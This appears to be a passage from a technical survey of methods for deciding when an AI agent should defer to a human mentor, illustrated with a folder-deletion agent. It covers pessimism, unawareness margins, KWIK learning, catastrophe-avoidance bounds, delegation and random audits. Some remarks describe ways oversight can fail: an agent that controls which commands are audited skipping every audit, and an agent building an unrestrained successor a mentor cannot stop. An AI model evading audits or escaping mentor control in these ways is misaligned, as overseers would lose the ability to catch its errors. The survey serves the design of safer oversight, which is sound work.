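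The most recent design is simpler. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do away with the set of plausible models and have the agent maximize ordinary expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. It defers to a mentor in two cases:

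1. Its expected value falls to −1 or below, which happens when something sufficiently novel has made the future uncertain.
2. A random draw comes up. The probability of this at step t is t^(−1/3), and the mentor then stays in control for a period that slowly lengthens.

The first trigger fires on average at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) times, where w is now the prior weight of the true world and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Ensuring that the agent is never the first to cause some event requires doubling L for every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The limit on deferrals doubles with L, so protection against more complicated failures may require many more deferrals.

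The random draws also become rarer, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem still leaves the mentor in control about 19 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 3 per cent after a billion. This schedule makes the proof work, but a practical version might need much less supervision.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several limitations. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything beyond all its mentors' abilities. It could also build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent design, like the earlier one it follows, isn't computable. They think it may be feasible to adapt neural networks for this purpose, and cite 2025 work that trained such networks to be pessimistic in a different context.

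## Allowing a margin for models the agent has not listed

Pessimism and minimax regret protect an agent only if its list includes some state in which the action does harm. A designer can instead calculate the value of asking as usual and add a correction for whatever the list leaves out. One correction reserves some probability for "something not listed". Another limits how far the actual value of asking can exceed the calculated value.

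### Reserving probability for something not listed

Suppose the designer makes the deletion agent move a probability r from "copy" to a state called "something not listed", in which deleting is worth −1,000 and archiving is still worth 6. The arithmetic is the same as when the agent gave "only copy" a small weight, so the agent asks once r exceeds about 0.09 per cent. This time, though, nobody has to think of sole copies. If deleting is worth only −100 in the unlisted state, r has to exceed about 0.9 per cent before the agent asks.

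The designer also has to decide which actions "something not listed" would make dangerous. If it causes a loss of 1,000 whatever the agent does, no answer can help the agent avoid that loss, and the calculated value of asking stays at 0.096. The decision is fairly easy when the choice is between deleting and archiving, because archiving changes so little. It is harder when every option could go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen.

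Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, handle this by defining a state as a list of what each action would lead to, with "none of the above" as one possible consequence. If each of two medicines can succeed, fail or do something unforeseen, there are nine states. Both medicines do something known in four of them, and only one has an unforeseen effect in another four, so finding out which would help a patient choose. In the ninth, both have unforeseen effects. The theory also assigns a "utility of the unknown", which is low for people who fear discoveries and high for people who are excited by them. It describes how such people choose, but doesn't specify what utility a designer should use.

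Another drawback of a uniform reserve is that it adds the same probability to every decision. Suppose r is 0.1 per cent everywhere, and the agent handles two kinds of folder, with the usual one in a thousand of each kind in use.

| | Familiar folders, high stakes | Unfamiliar folders, low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed payoff from deleting in an unlisted state | −2,000 | −100 |
| True share of folders in an unlisted state | 0 | 10% |
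| Calculated value of asking, with the reserve | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| Actual value of asking | 0.096 | 10.7 |
| Does the agent ask? | Yes | No |

The agent asks about the folders it understands and deletes the ones it doesn't. With a uniform reserve, whether it asks depends on the stakes rather than on how little it knows. For its ignorance to make it ask more, the reserve would have to be larger where it knows less.

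### An agent that knows it may be unaware

The agent that Halpern and colleagues sketch, which suspects that its list of models is incomplete, can't say what is missing, since it would then simply add the missing model. Instead it gives each action a a weight ξ(a), its estimate of the chance that the action will produce something none of its models can explain. It gives such a surprise the value v*. An action is then worth

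ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected payoff now + discounted value of later decisions)

where the agent calculates the second bracket from its listed models. A further rule, τ, adjusts the weights after each observation.

The agent guesses ξ, v* and τ itself, so an agent that is confidently wrong about folders may be just as wrong about its chance of being surprised by one. If ξ is zero for every action, the formula reduces to the ordinary calculation. If τ lowers ξ after each deletion that draws no complaint, the agent will gradually lose its doubts while destroying records whose loss nobody has noticed yet.

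Using a single v* for every action also causes problems when one of the actions is to ask. Suppose the agent gives both deleting and asking a 2 per cent chance of a surprise, gives archiving none, and ignores later decisions. With v* at −1,000, deleting is worth −10.30, asking −11.18 and archiving 6, so the agent archives. With v* at 100, deleting is worth 11.70 and asking 10.82, so it deletes. It never asks, whatever v* is, because the formula assigns the same value to learning from the owner that a file is the only copy as it does to destroying that copy. To use the formula for questions, a designer should give each action its own v*.

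### Learning a fact and learning a possibility

An answer can settle a question the agent already had ("this folder is in use") or raise a new one ("some of these folders are the only copy"). *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) values these two benefits separately. The value of awareness is the gain from taking every possible state into account when choosing, and the value of information is the further gain from learning which state is true.

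Thinking of a new possibility can be worth more or less than learning whether it is true. Suppose a traveller is packing for a place where rain and sun are equally likely. Having the right clothes is worth 2 and having the wrong ones is worth 0. The traveller has never considered rain, packs for sun, and gets 1 on average. If the bag has room for both sets of clothes, thinking of rain raises the average to 2, and a forecast then adds nothing. If the bag holds only one set, thinking of rain doesn't help, but a forecast raises the average from 1 to 2.

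The total gain is 1 in both cases. Quiggin proves a general version for someone who thinks of only one state, and who thinks of each state s with its true probability π(s). If y(s) is the most that person could get in state s, then

value of awareness + value of information = Σ π(s) (1 − π(s)) y(s)

The combined value of awareness and information doesn't depend on how well a single choice can cover several states at once, so any increase in the value of awareness is offset by an equal decrease in the value of information. The published version, Quiggin (2016), qualifies this slightly by making an exception for effects of scale.

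For the deletion agent, most of the actual value of asking comes from awareness. Learning that some folders are only copies is worth 16.3 per folder, and learning what each folder is adds 3.9. Over a thousand folders, a single question at the start about what kinds of folder the owner has could gain 16,300. Questions about each folder would then gain another 3,916, minus 1,000 for asking them. The agent won't recognize the value of the opening question on its own, but a designer can require the agent to ask it.

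Becoming aware of new possibilities can also mislead an agent. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that if an agent misreads what its changing awareness reveals, information can have negative value for it even when its probabilities for the events it knows about are correct, so Good's theorem does not hold.

### A limit on what the calculation can miss

A designer who doesn't want to invent a new state can work from the size of the possible error. Let b(s) be the agent's probability for state s and p(s) the true one, and let e be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let R(s) be the regret, in state s, of the action the agent would take without asking. Let D be the largest value of R(s) in any state, listed or not. This is the most an answer could save. Then

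actual value of asking ≤ calculated value of a perfect answer + eD

The proof takes four steps:

1. The calculated value of a perfect answer is Σ b(s) R(s), and the actual value is Σ p(s) R(s). Both sums include the unlisted states, where b(s) is zero.
2. The gap between them is Σ [p(s) − b(s)] R(s).
3. Drop the states in which p(s) is below b(s). Regret is never negative, so this can only increase the sum. In the remaining states, replace R(s) with D, which can only increase it again.
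4. The remaining differences p(s) − b(s) add up to e, so the gap is at most eD.

An imperfect answer is never worth more than a perfect one, so the limit covers unreliable owners too.

If one folder in fifty is a sole copy, e is 0.02 and D is 1,006, so the limit is 0.096 + 0.02 × 1,006 = 20.216. This equals the actual value of asking because the agent has moved all the missing probability from the state where deleting does most harm to one where it does none. The same formula works for errors about listed states. On the busier server, the agent believes one folder in a thousand is in use, but the true figure is 12 in a thousand, so e is 0.011 and D is 96. The limit is 0.096 + 0.011 × 96 = 1.152, which again equals the actual value.

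The rule is then to ask when the calculated value plus eD exceeds the cost of asking. If e and D are large enough, the agent skips a question only when asking would not have been worth its cost on average. But it may also ask when asking isn't worth the cost. With e at 0.02, it asks about every folder, and if its original probabilities were right, it ends up 904 worse off per thousand folders than if it had deleted them all.

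Adding eD gives the same arithmetic as a reserve, but the two corrections lead to different actions when the owner is away. A reserve changes the agent's beliefs, so once it passes about 0.39 per cent the agent archives by default. Adding eD changes only the decision to ask, so an agent that can't reach anybody still deletes. For irreversible actions, the designer should therefore add a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

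It is also easy to set D too low by looking only at the listed states. In the deletion example, that would give a D of 96 and a limit of 2.016, which is enough to make the agent ask but only a tenth of the actual value. It is better to reduce the real D. If deleted folders go to a recycle bin and the worst remaining harm is an outage, D actually is 96, and the agent asks only when e exceeds 0.94 per cent.

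### When the agent decides many times

An agent that learns as it goes can do worse than this one-off limit suggests, because an early mistake changes what it sees afterwards. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study an agent that makes H decisions in a row using Thompson sampling, the method of acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis. Let e now be the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the true distribution of environments, and let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of any two actions. Compared with the same method using the correct prior, the agent's total expected reward differs by at most

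2H²eB

The square comes from two effects. At each of the H steps, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with probability at most about 2e. After a changed choice, the agent sees different results and may lose up to B on every remaining step.

With e at 0.02 and B at 1, the limit over ten decisions is 4. Over 25 decisions it is 25, the same as if the agent lost everything on every step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no general limit can be lower by more than a constant factor, because some priors do almost that badly. They wanted a result for short runs, where a small weight on the truth has little time to grow. One example is a news site that gets only a few chances to learn what a new reader likes.

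The guarantee also depends on how the agent turns beliefs into actions. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a method that always picks one particular action if the prior gives any probability to that action being best, so moving a millionth of the probability can change everything the method does. Their theorem covers methods whose choices shift gradually as beliefs shift. It does not cover the deletion agent, which switches abruptly from deleting to archiving when the probability that a folder is in use passes 0.04.

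### Penalizing distance from the model

Economists have also built caution into the value of each action. In a rule due to Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the agent starts from a model q but imagines an opponent who may replace it with any other distribution p, at a price that rises with the distance. An action's value is

V(a) = the smallest value, over all p, of E[u(a, s) | p] + λ KL(p ‖ q)

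where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the price of moving away from the model. A low λ means that the agent trusts the model little. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a general form of the rule from axioms about choice. It allows a whole set of models, and the opponent can start from whichever suits it best.

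With the original two states, the deletion agent's values are:

| λ | Delete | Archive | Ask, at a cost of 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.68 | 6 | 9.00 | Delete |
| 20 | 7.25 | 6 | 9.00 | Ask |
| 0.1 | −89.31 | 6 | 5.69 | Archive |

At λ = 20, the agent evaluates deletion as if 13 per cent of folders were in use. As λ approaches zero, its decision rule becomes the worst-case rule, and it archives without asking.

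This caution only adds weight to dangers that the model already includes. The divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to a state that q rules out, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues build this property into the divergences they use. The agent's model leaves out "only copy", so that state never enters the calculation at any λ. If a monitoring tool rules out "in use" as well, deleting is worth 10 however little the agent trusts its model.

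Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, sort distances between distributions by whether they can "pop" a scenario, which means giving it positive probability when the original model gave it zero. Total variation can do this, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot. If the agent guards against every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.02, and its scenarios include "only copy", its worst-case payoffs are −10.30 for deleting, 6 for archiving and 8.92 for asking, so it asks. But a scenario can pop only if it is already included, with a payoff for each action.

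### Setting the margin from past surprises

All these methods require someone to choose a number. The obvious source for e is the agent's record of surprises, the answers or outcomes that fit nothing on its list. If 20 folders in a thousand turned out to be something unlisted, e should be at least 0.02. It should be somewhat higher if the agent may also have misjudged the listed states. This happened on the busier server, where e was 0.011 with no surprises.

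A record with no surprises doesn't justify setting e to zero. If a share e of folders is unlisted, the chance of meeting none of them in N independent folders is (1 − e)^N, which stays above 5 per cent until e reaches about 3/N. After a thousand folders without a surprise, e could still be 0.3 per cent. If the worst loss D is 1,000, eD is then about 3, and the agent should keep asking. Under the rule, it can stop only after about 3,300 folders without a surprise, or about 33,000 if D is 10,000.

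These figures assume that the agent would have noticed every surprise. If only one lost archive in ten is ever discovered, a thousand deletions with no noticed surprise are compatible with an e of 3 per cent. N should include only folders whose true contents somebody has established. This rules out using a log of outages, and it is one reason to ask some questions at random.

The usual statistical method for setting the distance from data also misses states the agent has not listed. As Love and Bayraksan explain, the limit it sets shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with two listed states and 2,000 observed deletions, the limit is about 0.00096. If outages in the log occur at the expected rate, this limit lets the probability of "in use" rise from 0.1 per cent to roughly 0.27 per cent, which is too little to make the agent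 ask, and it leaves the probability of "only copy" at zero.

In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) makes the agent more cautious the worse its models have fitted past observations. The agent calculates the log-likelihood ratio between its best listed model and the best model in a much wider set of alternatives, then divides it by both the number of observations and a constant c. The result replaces 1/λ in the penalty.

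Lanzani's simplest example is a bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent can bet on either side, winning or losing 1, or stay out. It considers only two models, one with heads at 90 per cent and the other at 40 per cent. The 40 per cent model fits better, so an agent that maximizes expected utility ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. Because the misfit never goes away, an agent following his rule eventually stays out if c is below 0.2.

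Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff does not fall far below what it could have guaranteed, and is close to the best possible if its models are nearly right. The proof requires that the same listed model fits best whatever the agent does. In some problems, any rule that reacts much more or much less strongly to misfit loses one of the two guarantees. The agent may also cycle between caution and boldness. Cautious actions produce results that the models explain well, so the agent's concern fades and it becomes bolder, until new failures make it cautious again. An agent that used such a rule to decide when to ask might stop asking after each period in which its models fit well.

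The rule wouldn't save the sole copies. Lanzani assumes that no observation rules out a listed model, so the rule doesn't cover an owner's reply that has zero probability under every listed model. On the original server, where the outage log fits the model perfectly, the agent's concern would fade to zero.

After a real surprise, the agent could have reason to lower e or to raise it. Once it adds "only copy" to its list, that possibility no longer counts towards the unlisted share, which is a reason to lower e. But the surprise can also suggest that more is missing from the list than the agent had assumed. Karni and Vierø allow a discovery to reduce, increase or leave unchanged a person's sense of how much remains unknown. Explorers who mapped a new region had less left to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA led to questions that nobody had thought to ask. A designer who learns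 about sole copies from a single complaint should probably treat it like the DNA discovery, and raise e until somebody has checked what else is in the folders.

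## Asking when a situation is unlike earlier ones

Setting a margin requires an estimate of how much the agent's list leaves out. Some rules for asking need neither that estimate nor a probability for each state. Under these rules, the agent asks when a case differs too much from those it has already asked about, or when the hypotheses that still fit its experience conflict. Such a rule can lead an agent to ask about a danger nobody listed, if the danger comes with something the agent can see is new.

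### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

In 2008, the computer scientists Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK. For each case, a KWIK learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know" and learn the answer. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. In the simplest version, every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about every case. The learner keeps the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far, and asks for the answer to a new case unless they all agree on it.

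Suppose the deletion agent assumes that services use the folders on exactly one of eight servers and that all other folders are copies. It has eight hypotheses, one for each server. A folder on server 1 is in use under the first hypothesis and a copy under the other seven, so the agent asks the owner about it. If the owner says "copy", the agent drops the first hypothesis, and if the owner says "in use", it drops the other seven. Each question is about a folder on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, so every answer rules out at least one, and the agent needs at most seven questions to get from eight hypotheses to one.

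The agent doesn't weigh the hypotheses, so a single hypothesis that disagrees with the others is enough to make it ask. This can lead to many questions. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each folder, which makes 1,024 kinds, and exactly one kind is in use. The agent may have to ask 1,023 times before it finds that kind. An agent that always guessed "copy" and learned from its errors would make only one mistake, so the 1,023 questions are worthwhile only if that mistake would be very harmful.

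The limit of seven questions holds only if one of the eight hypotheses is true. Suppose services use folders on both server 3 and server 6. When the agent first asks about a folder on server 3, the owner says "in use", which rules out seven hypotheses. Under the remaining one, everything on server 6 is a copy, so the agent deletes it all without asking again. Asking about server 6 as well would have ruled out the last hypothesis and shown the agent that its list was wrong, but the agent stops asking after the first "in use" from either server. All eight hypotheses also imply that any folder on a ninth server is a copy, so they could all be wrong about it from the start.

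### Allowing for imperfect hypotheses

In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) note that KWIK by definition covers only learners that can represent the environment without error, which they call a major limitation. Their "agnostic" version allows some error. They show that an efficient agnostic learner still leads to an efficient method for choosing actions, but that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

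A simple repair of the eight-server rule shows where extra questions can come from. Suppose the agent drops a hypothesis only after it has been wrong more than m times, and the best hypothesis is wrong at most m times. Each question uses up at least one error. The best hypothesis can absorb m of them and each of the others m + 1, so the agent asks at most

m + 7(m + 1) = 8m + 7 questions

When m = 0, the limit is the original seven. If server 6 holds 100 live folders, the hypothesis about server 3 is wrong about all of them, so m must be at least 100 and the limit rises to 807. Someone also has to choose m without knowing how wrong the best hypothesis is.

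Even after asking all those questions, the agent can still be wrong. Whenever it acts without asking, it does what the best hypothesis recommends, and that hypothesis may recommend deleting live folders. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) prove this type of guarantee for classifiers that may decline to answer. With high probability, every answer their method gives matches that of the best predictor in the class. For the deletion agent, that predictor could be the hypothesis that everything on server 6 is safe to delete.

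### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of possible worlds with a list of possible policies and a measure of distance between situations. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

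The product matters because small risks accumulate. An agent that gets a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand. Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per round go to zero, which still allows any number of fatal mistakes. Plaut and colleagues require the gap between the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds and the agent's to go to zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks must also go to zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

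The agent can transfer what it learns to similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, the mentor's action for x′ must be nearly as safe in x as the mentor's action for x:

|chance of safety in x with the action for x − chance of safety in x with the action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. The constant L says how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance.

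Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the situations into many narrow strips. In each strip, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can learn nothing about the next strip from an answer about this one.

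Suppose there are a million rounds, spread evenly over 10,000 strips, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe at most once in 20,000 times, and once in 40,000 on average. At least 9,000 strips never get a question, so the agent guesses in about 900,000 rounds or more. If it's wrong half the time, it makes 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of survival is about

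exp(−450,000 / 40,000) = exp(−11.25)

or one in 77,000. No single mistake was very dangerous, and the agent could always transfer advice to nearby cases.

### Learning the mentor's policy

The mentor in that proof follows an arbitrarily complicated policy. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. They offer two versions of this condition:

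1. The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary, choosing cases one at a time, can force on the best deterministic learner. For any list of eight policies it is at most three.
2. The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which it contains a policy for every combination of answers. The class "delete folders older than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of one, because no cutoff deletes the newer of two folders and keeps the older. This version also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region.

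The agent starts with equal weights on the policies in the class, or on a finite set that approximates them. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of each policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights, and note the action it proposes.
3. Among the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about, find the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
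4. If the distance is above a threshold, treat the case as unfamiliar and ask. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the agent proposes a wrong action, and the distance check limits how dangerous a wrong action can be. For situations described by n features, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

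### One bound in numbers

A later paper restates the method in a way that gives one bound with no hidden constants. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, let the agent ask k random questions on average over T rounds, with a distance threshold of ε. If there are two possible actions and the class has Littlestone dimension d, the argument has three steps:

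1. On the rounds with random questions, the agent's proposals are wrong at most d times on average.
2. These rounds are a random sample, so over all T rounds the proposals are wrong at most dT/k times on average.
3. When the agent follows a wrong proposal, a similar case is within ε, so the extra risk is at most Lε.

Its total extra risk is therefore at most

L × ε × d × T/k

For a million decisions, with one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, L = 1 and d = 3, the settings that Plaut and colleagues recommend are k = 31,623 and ε = 0.001. The limit is 1 × 0.001 × 3 × 31.6 = 0.095, so with a perfectly safe mentor the agent has at most a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe across all of them. It asks at random about 3 per cent of the time. The distance check adds roughly 2,000 questions, though the bound on that number leaves out a constant factor.

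With more features, the same settings give much weaker results:

| Features | Random questions per million decisions | Limit on the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 30% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 160% |

With ten features, the agent asks in more than half of the rounds and the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit would fall back to 9.5 per cent only with about 10³³ decisions. A smaller ε doesn't solve this, because the number of questions from the distance check can grow as 1/εⁿ. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely useful when there are many features. They suggest that collecting examples in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions.

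### Mistakes that change what comes next

The main result of the 2025 paper concerns agents whose actions affect the situations they meet later. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which. Much of the earlier work avoids this problem by letting the agent start again, assuming it can recover from every error, or judging it only on the situations it reaches. Under the last approach, an agent that has chosen the bad action counts as successful from then on, because nothing it does afterwards makes a difference.

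Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards, where each round's reward is between 0 and 1. If similar situations also lead to similar next situations and rewards, the agent loses at most T + 1 times the extra risk calculated above. The factor of T + 1 arises because an error may take the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone, and it can then lose up to 1 in every remaining round. In the example with one feature, the agent loses at most about 95,000 out of a possible million.

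As the number of rounds T grows, the average loss per decision and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible errors and unlimited possible situations. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because finding a suitable finite set of policies takes so much computation.

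### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a guarantee for irreversible errors by using unanimity instead of distance. These errors lead to traps, which are states that permanently prevent the agent from getting the reward it could have had. The agent can act on its own or delegate to an advisor, and when it delegates, it sees what the advisor does and what follows.

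The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and, in every state, takes some optimal action with more than a minimum probability. It needn't be good at the task. If no action is a trap, even an advisor that chooses at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegated to it would perform badly however long it ran.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The agent works as follows:

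1. Give the hypotheses equal probabilities at the start.
2. Choose a policy by Thompson sampling, keeping each drawn hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. If any of them says that the advisor would never take this action here, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities after each observation, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

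An action the advisor might take can't be a trap, so Kosoy's agent can treat an action as safe once every remaining hypothesis says the advisor might take it. The agent uses its prior to choose a policy and to discard hypotheses. Even an unlikely hypothesis can force the agent to delegate if its probability is above the threshold for discarding it.

The theorem limits both the reward lost and the number of delegations. It covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and its guarantee is weak over short periods. With eight hypotheses, two actions and an advisor that acts optimally at least one time in ten, the limit on lost reward falls to 10 per cent only when the agent plans over about 65 billion decisions. Even that figure assumes that the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and that recoverable mistakes lose no reward.

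The true world and the true advisor must also be among the agent's hypotheses. If, under every hypothesis, the owner might delete a certain kind of folder, the agent deletes such a folder without delegating, even if the real owner never would. This is the same failure as in the eight-server example. Like the mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design, the advisor can't prevent an error if the agent never consults it.

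### What the distance leaves out

Plaut and colleagues argue that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to intelligence. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. They say that if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This makes it easier to satisfy the assumption that knowledge transfers between similar situations, but only someone who knows about the jump can choose that encoding.

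Plaut and colleagues also point out that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, only how far a new case is from earlier ones. This is still demanding, because the agent has to measure that distance in an encoding where local generalization holds. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. An agent that relied on the detector trained on airplanes, cats and trucks would not have asked about most of the dogs, because that detector rarely flagged them as unfamiliar.

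Suppose the owner has let the agent delete a cache, a folder of temporary files that a program can rebuild. The next folder is about the same size and age but holds the only copy of some records. The agent measures the distance between the two folders as 0.01. If deleting the records is certain to cause a catastrophe and archiving them is safe, L must be at least 100. The 9.5 per cent limit in the example with one feature then becomes 950 per cent. To bring the limit back to 9.5 per cent, the designer would have to lower the threshold from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the distance check might then produce about 200,000 questions instead of 2,000. If the two folders look identical to the agent, no value of L is large enough, and the lower bound for indistinguishable worlds applies.

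Even when the agent notices that something is new, one harmless answer can make it stop asking. In the earlier example, of a thousand folders, 12 sole copies and 49 ordinary copies are in an old format. Suppose the agent measures the distance between cases by format alone. It asks about the first old-format folder, and about four times in five that folder is an ordinary copy, which the owner deletes. The next time a policy proposes deleting an old-format folder, the agent finds a matching case at distance zero and goes ahead. Only its random questions can now warn it about the sole copies. If the agent asked about ten old-format folders before treating the format as familiar, the chance of seeing only ordinary copies would fall to about 9 per cent.

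A designer can also add features. If one feature were the number of other copies in the backups, a folder of irreplaceable records would look very different from every cache, and the agent would ask about it even if "only copy" were not on any list. But the designer has to think of checking the backups. Adding many features in case one of them matters makes most folders look unfamiliar, and the number of questions grows as quickly as the table above suggests.

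## Triggers set outside the agent: random audits, second models and searches for errors

An external trigger is a rule that makes an agent ask because of something the agent does not compute, such as a random draw, a second model's output, or a person's search for the agent's mistakes. These triggers don't depend on the agent's confidence, so they can reveal errors it doesn't suspect. For example, once an agent treats an old file format as familiar, its own estimate won't prompt it to ask about sole copies in that format, but a random question can still warn it about them.

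### Random audits

A random audit covers the cases that the agent would have handled without asking. For example, the storage system could stop one in 20 delete commands at random and ask the owner whether to run it. The agent must not control which commands are chosen, because an agent that values an answer at 0.096 and loses 1 by asking would skip every audit if it could.

The designer can work out how many audits to run in the same way as for a record without surprises. If a share e of these cases are errors, the number of audits that gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one is

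n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

The table shows what this means when the system audits 5 per cent of decisions.

| Error rate | Audits needed | Decisions this takes | Errors that no audit stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 | 57 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 11,960 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 57 |

The last column stays the same because it depends on the audit share, not on how rare the error is. With an audit share of q, the agent makes (1 − q)/q errors on average before an audit catches one. That is 19 errors at a share of 5 per cent, 4 at 20 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. A rarer error takes longer to find but does just as much harm before it is found. In the deletion example, losing 57 sole copies instead of archiving them costs about 57,000.

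In those first 2,980 decisions, the audits themselves save about 3 of the 60 sole copies. They save many more if a designer uses the results to correct the agent. Over 100,000 folders, the agent would meet 2,000 sole copies, and correcting it after the first 60 protects the other 1,940. But if a single error would be a catastrophe, one will probably happen before an audit reveals the problem.

A small number of audits also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 149 audits find three errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.4 to 5.8 per cent.

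### Auditing some cases more than others

If a designer audits large folders more often than small ones, the share of errors among the audited cases no longer matches the share among all cases. Weighting each error by the inverse of its audit probability corrects this. An error audited with probability q counts as 1/q errors when an audit finds it and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts as q × 1/q = 1.

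Suppose the agent handles 9,000 small folders, audited at 2 per cent, and 1,000 large ones, audited at 20 per cent. The audits find 3 errors among the small folders and 8 among the large ones.

1. The raw error rate is 11 out of about 380 audits, or 2.9 per cent.
2. The 3 errors in small folders stand for 3/0.02 = 150, and the 8 in large folders for 8/0.2 = 40.
3. The estimated total is 190 errors in 10,000 folders, or 1.9 per cent.

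The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off. Here the standard error is about 87, nearly all of it from the small folders, where one more discovery would have added 50 to the total. The method also fails for any kind of folder with an audit probability of zero. If the system never audits folders on a particular server, for example, the estimate leaves out every error there.

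The designer can use the same weighting to estimate losses. If each audit records the loss the wrong action would have caused, they can divide that loss by the audit probability and add up the results. This works even if the agent never listed the state responsible.

### How few random questions are enough?

An agent can also use random questions to learn which action to take. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, study a forecaster who sees the true outcome only when he asks for it, and who can't ask often. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, sets out a simple method. The forecaster gives every action the same weight at first, then repeats these steps:

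1. Choose an action at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. Toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability ε. On tails, leave the weights alone.
3. On heads, ask for the outcome, work out what each action would have lost, and divide each loss by ε. Reduce the weight of each action according to the result.

Dividing by ε is the inverse weighting from the audit example. With losses between 0 and 1, N actions and an average of m questions, the forecaster's expected regret per round is at most

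√(2 ln N / m)

Regret here is the extra loss compared with the best single action for the whole run. The formula doesn't include the number of rounds, so a given number of questions gives the same limit for a million decisions as for a billion. If the run has no fixed length, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the average regret can still fall to zero when the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

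The limit is loose for a short run. Payoffs in the deletion example range from −1,000 to 10, so a loss of 1 in the formula corresponds to 1,010 in the example. With a choice between deleting and archiving, the limit on regret after 149 questions is about 97 per folder, although an agent that deletes everything has a regret of only 16.3. The limit falls below 16.3 after about 5,300 questions. It is high because it must hold for every possible sequence of folders, including one that an adversary arranges. In a stable setting, a designer who finds one sole copy in 149 audits can draw the right conclusion much sooner.

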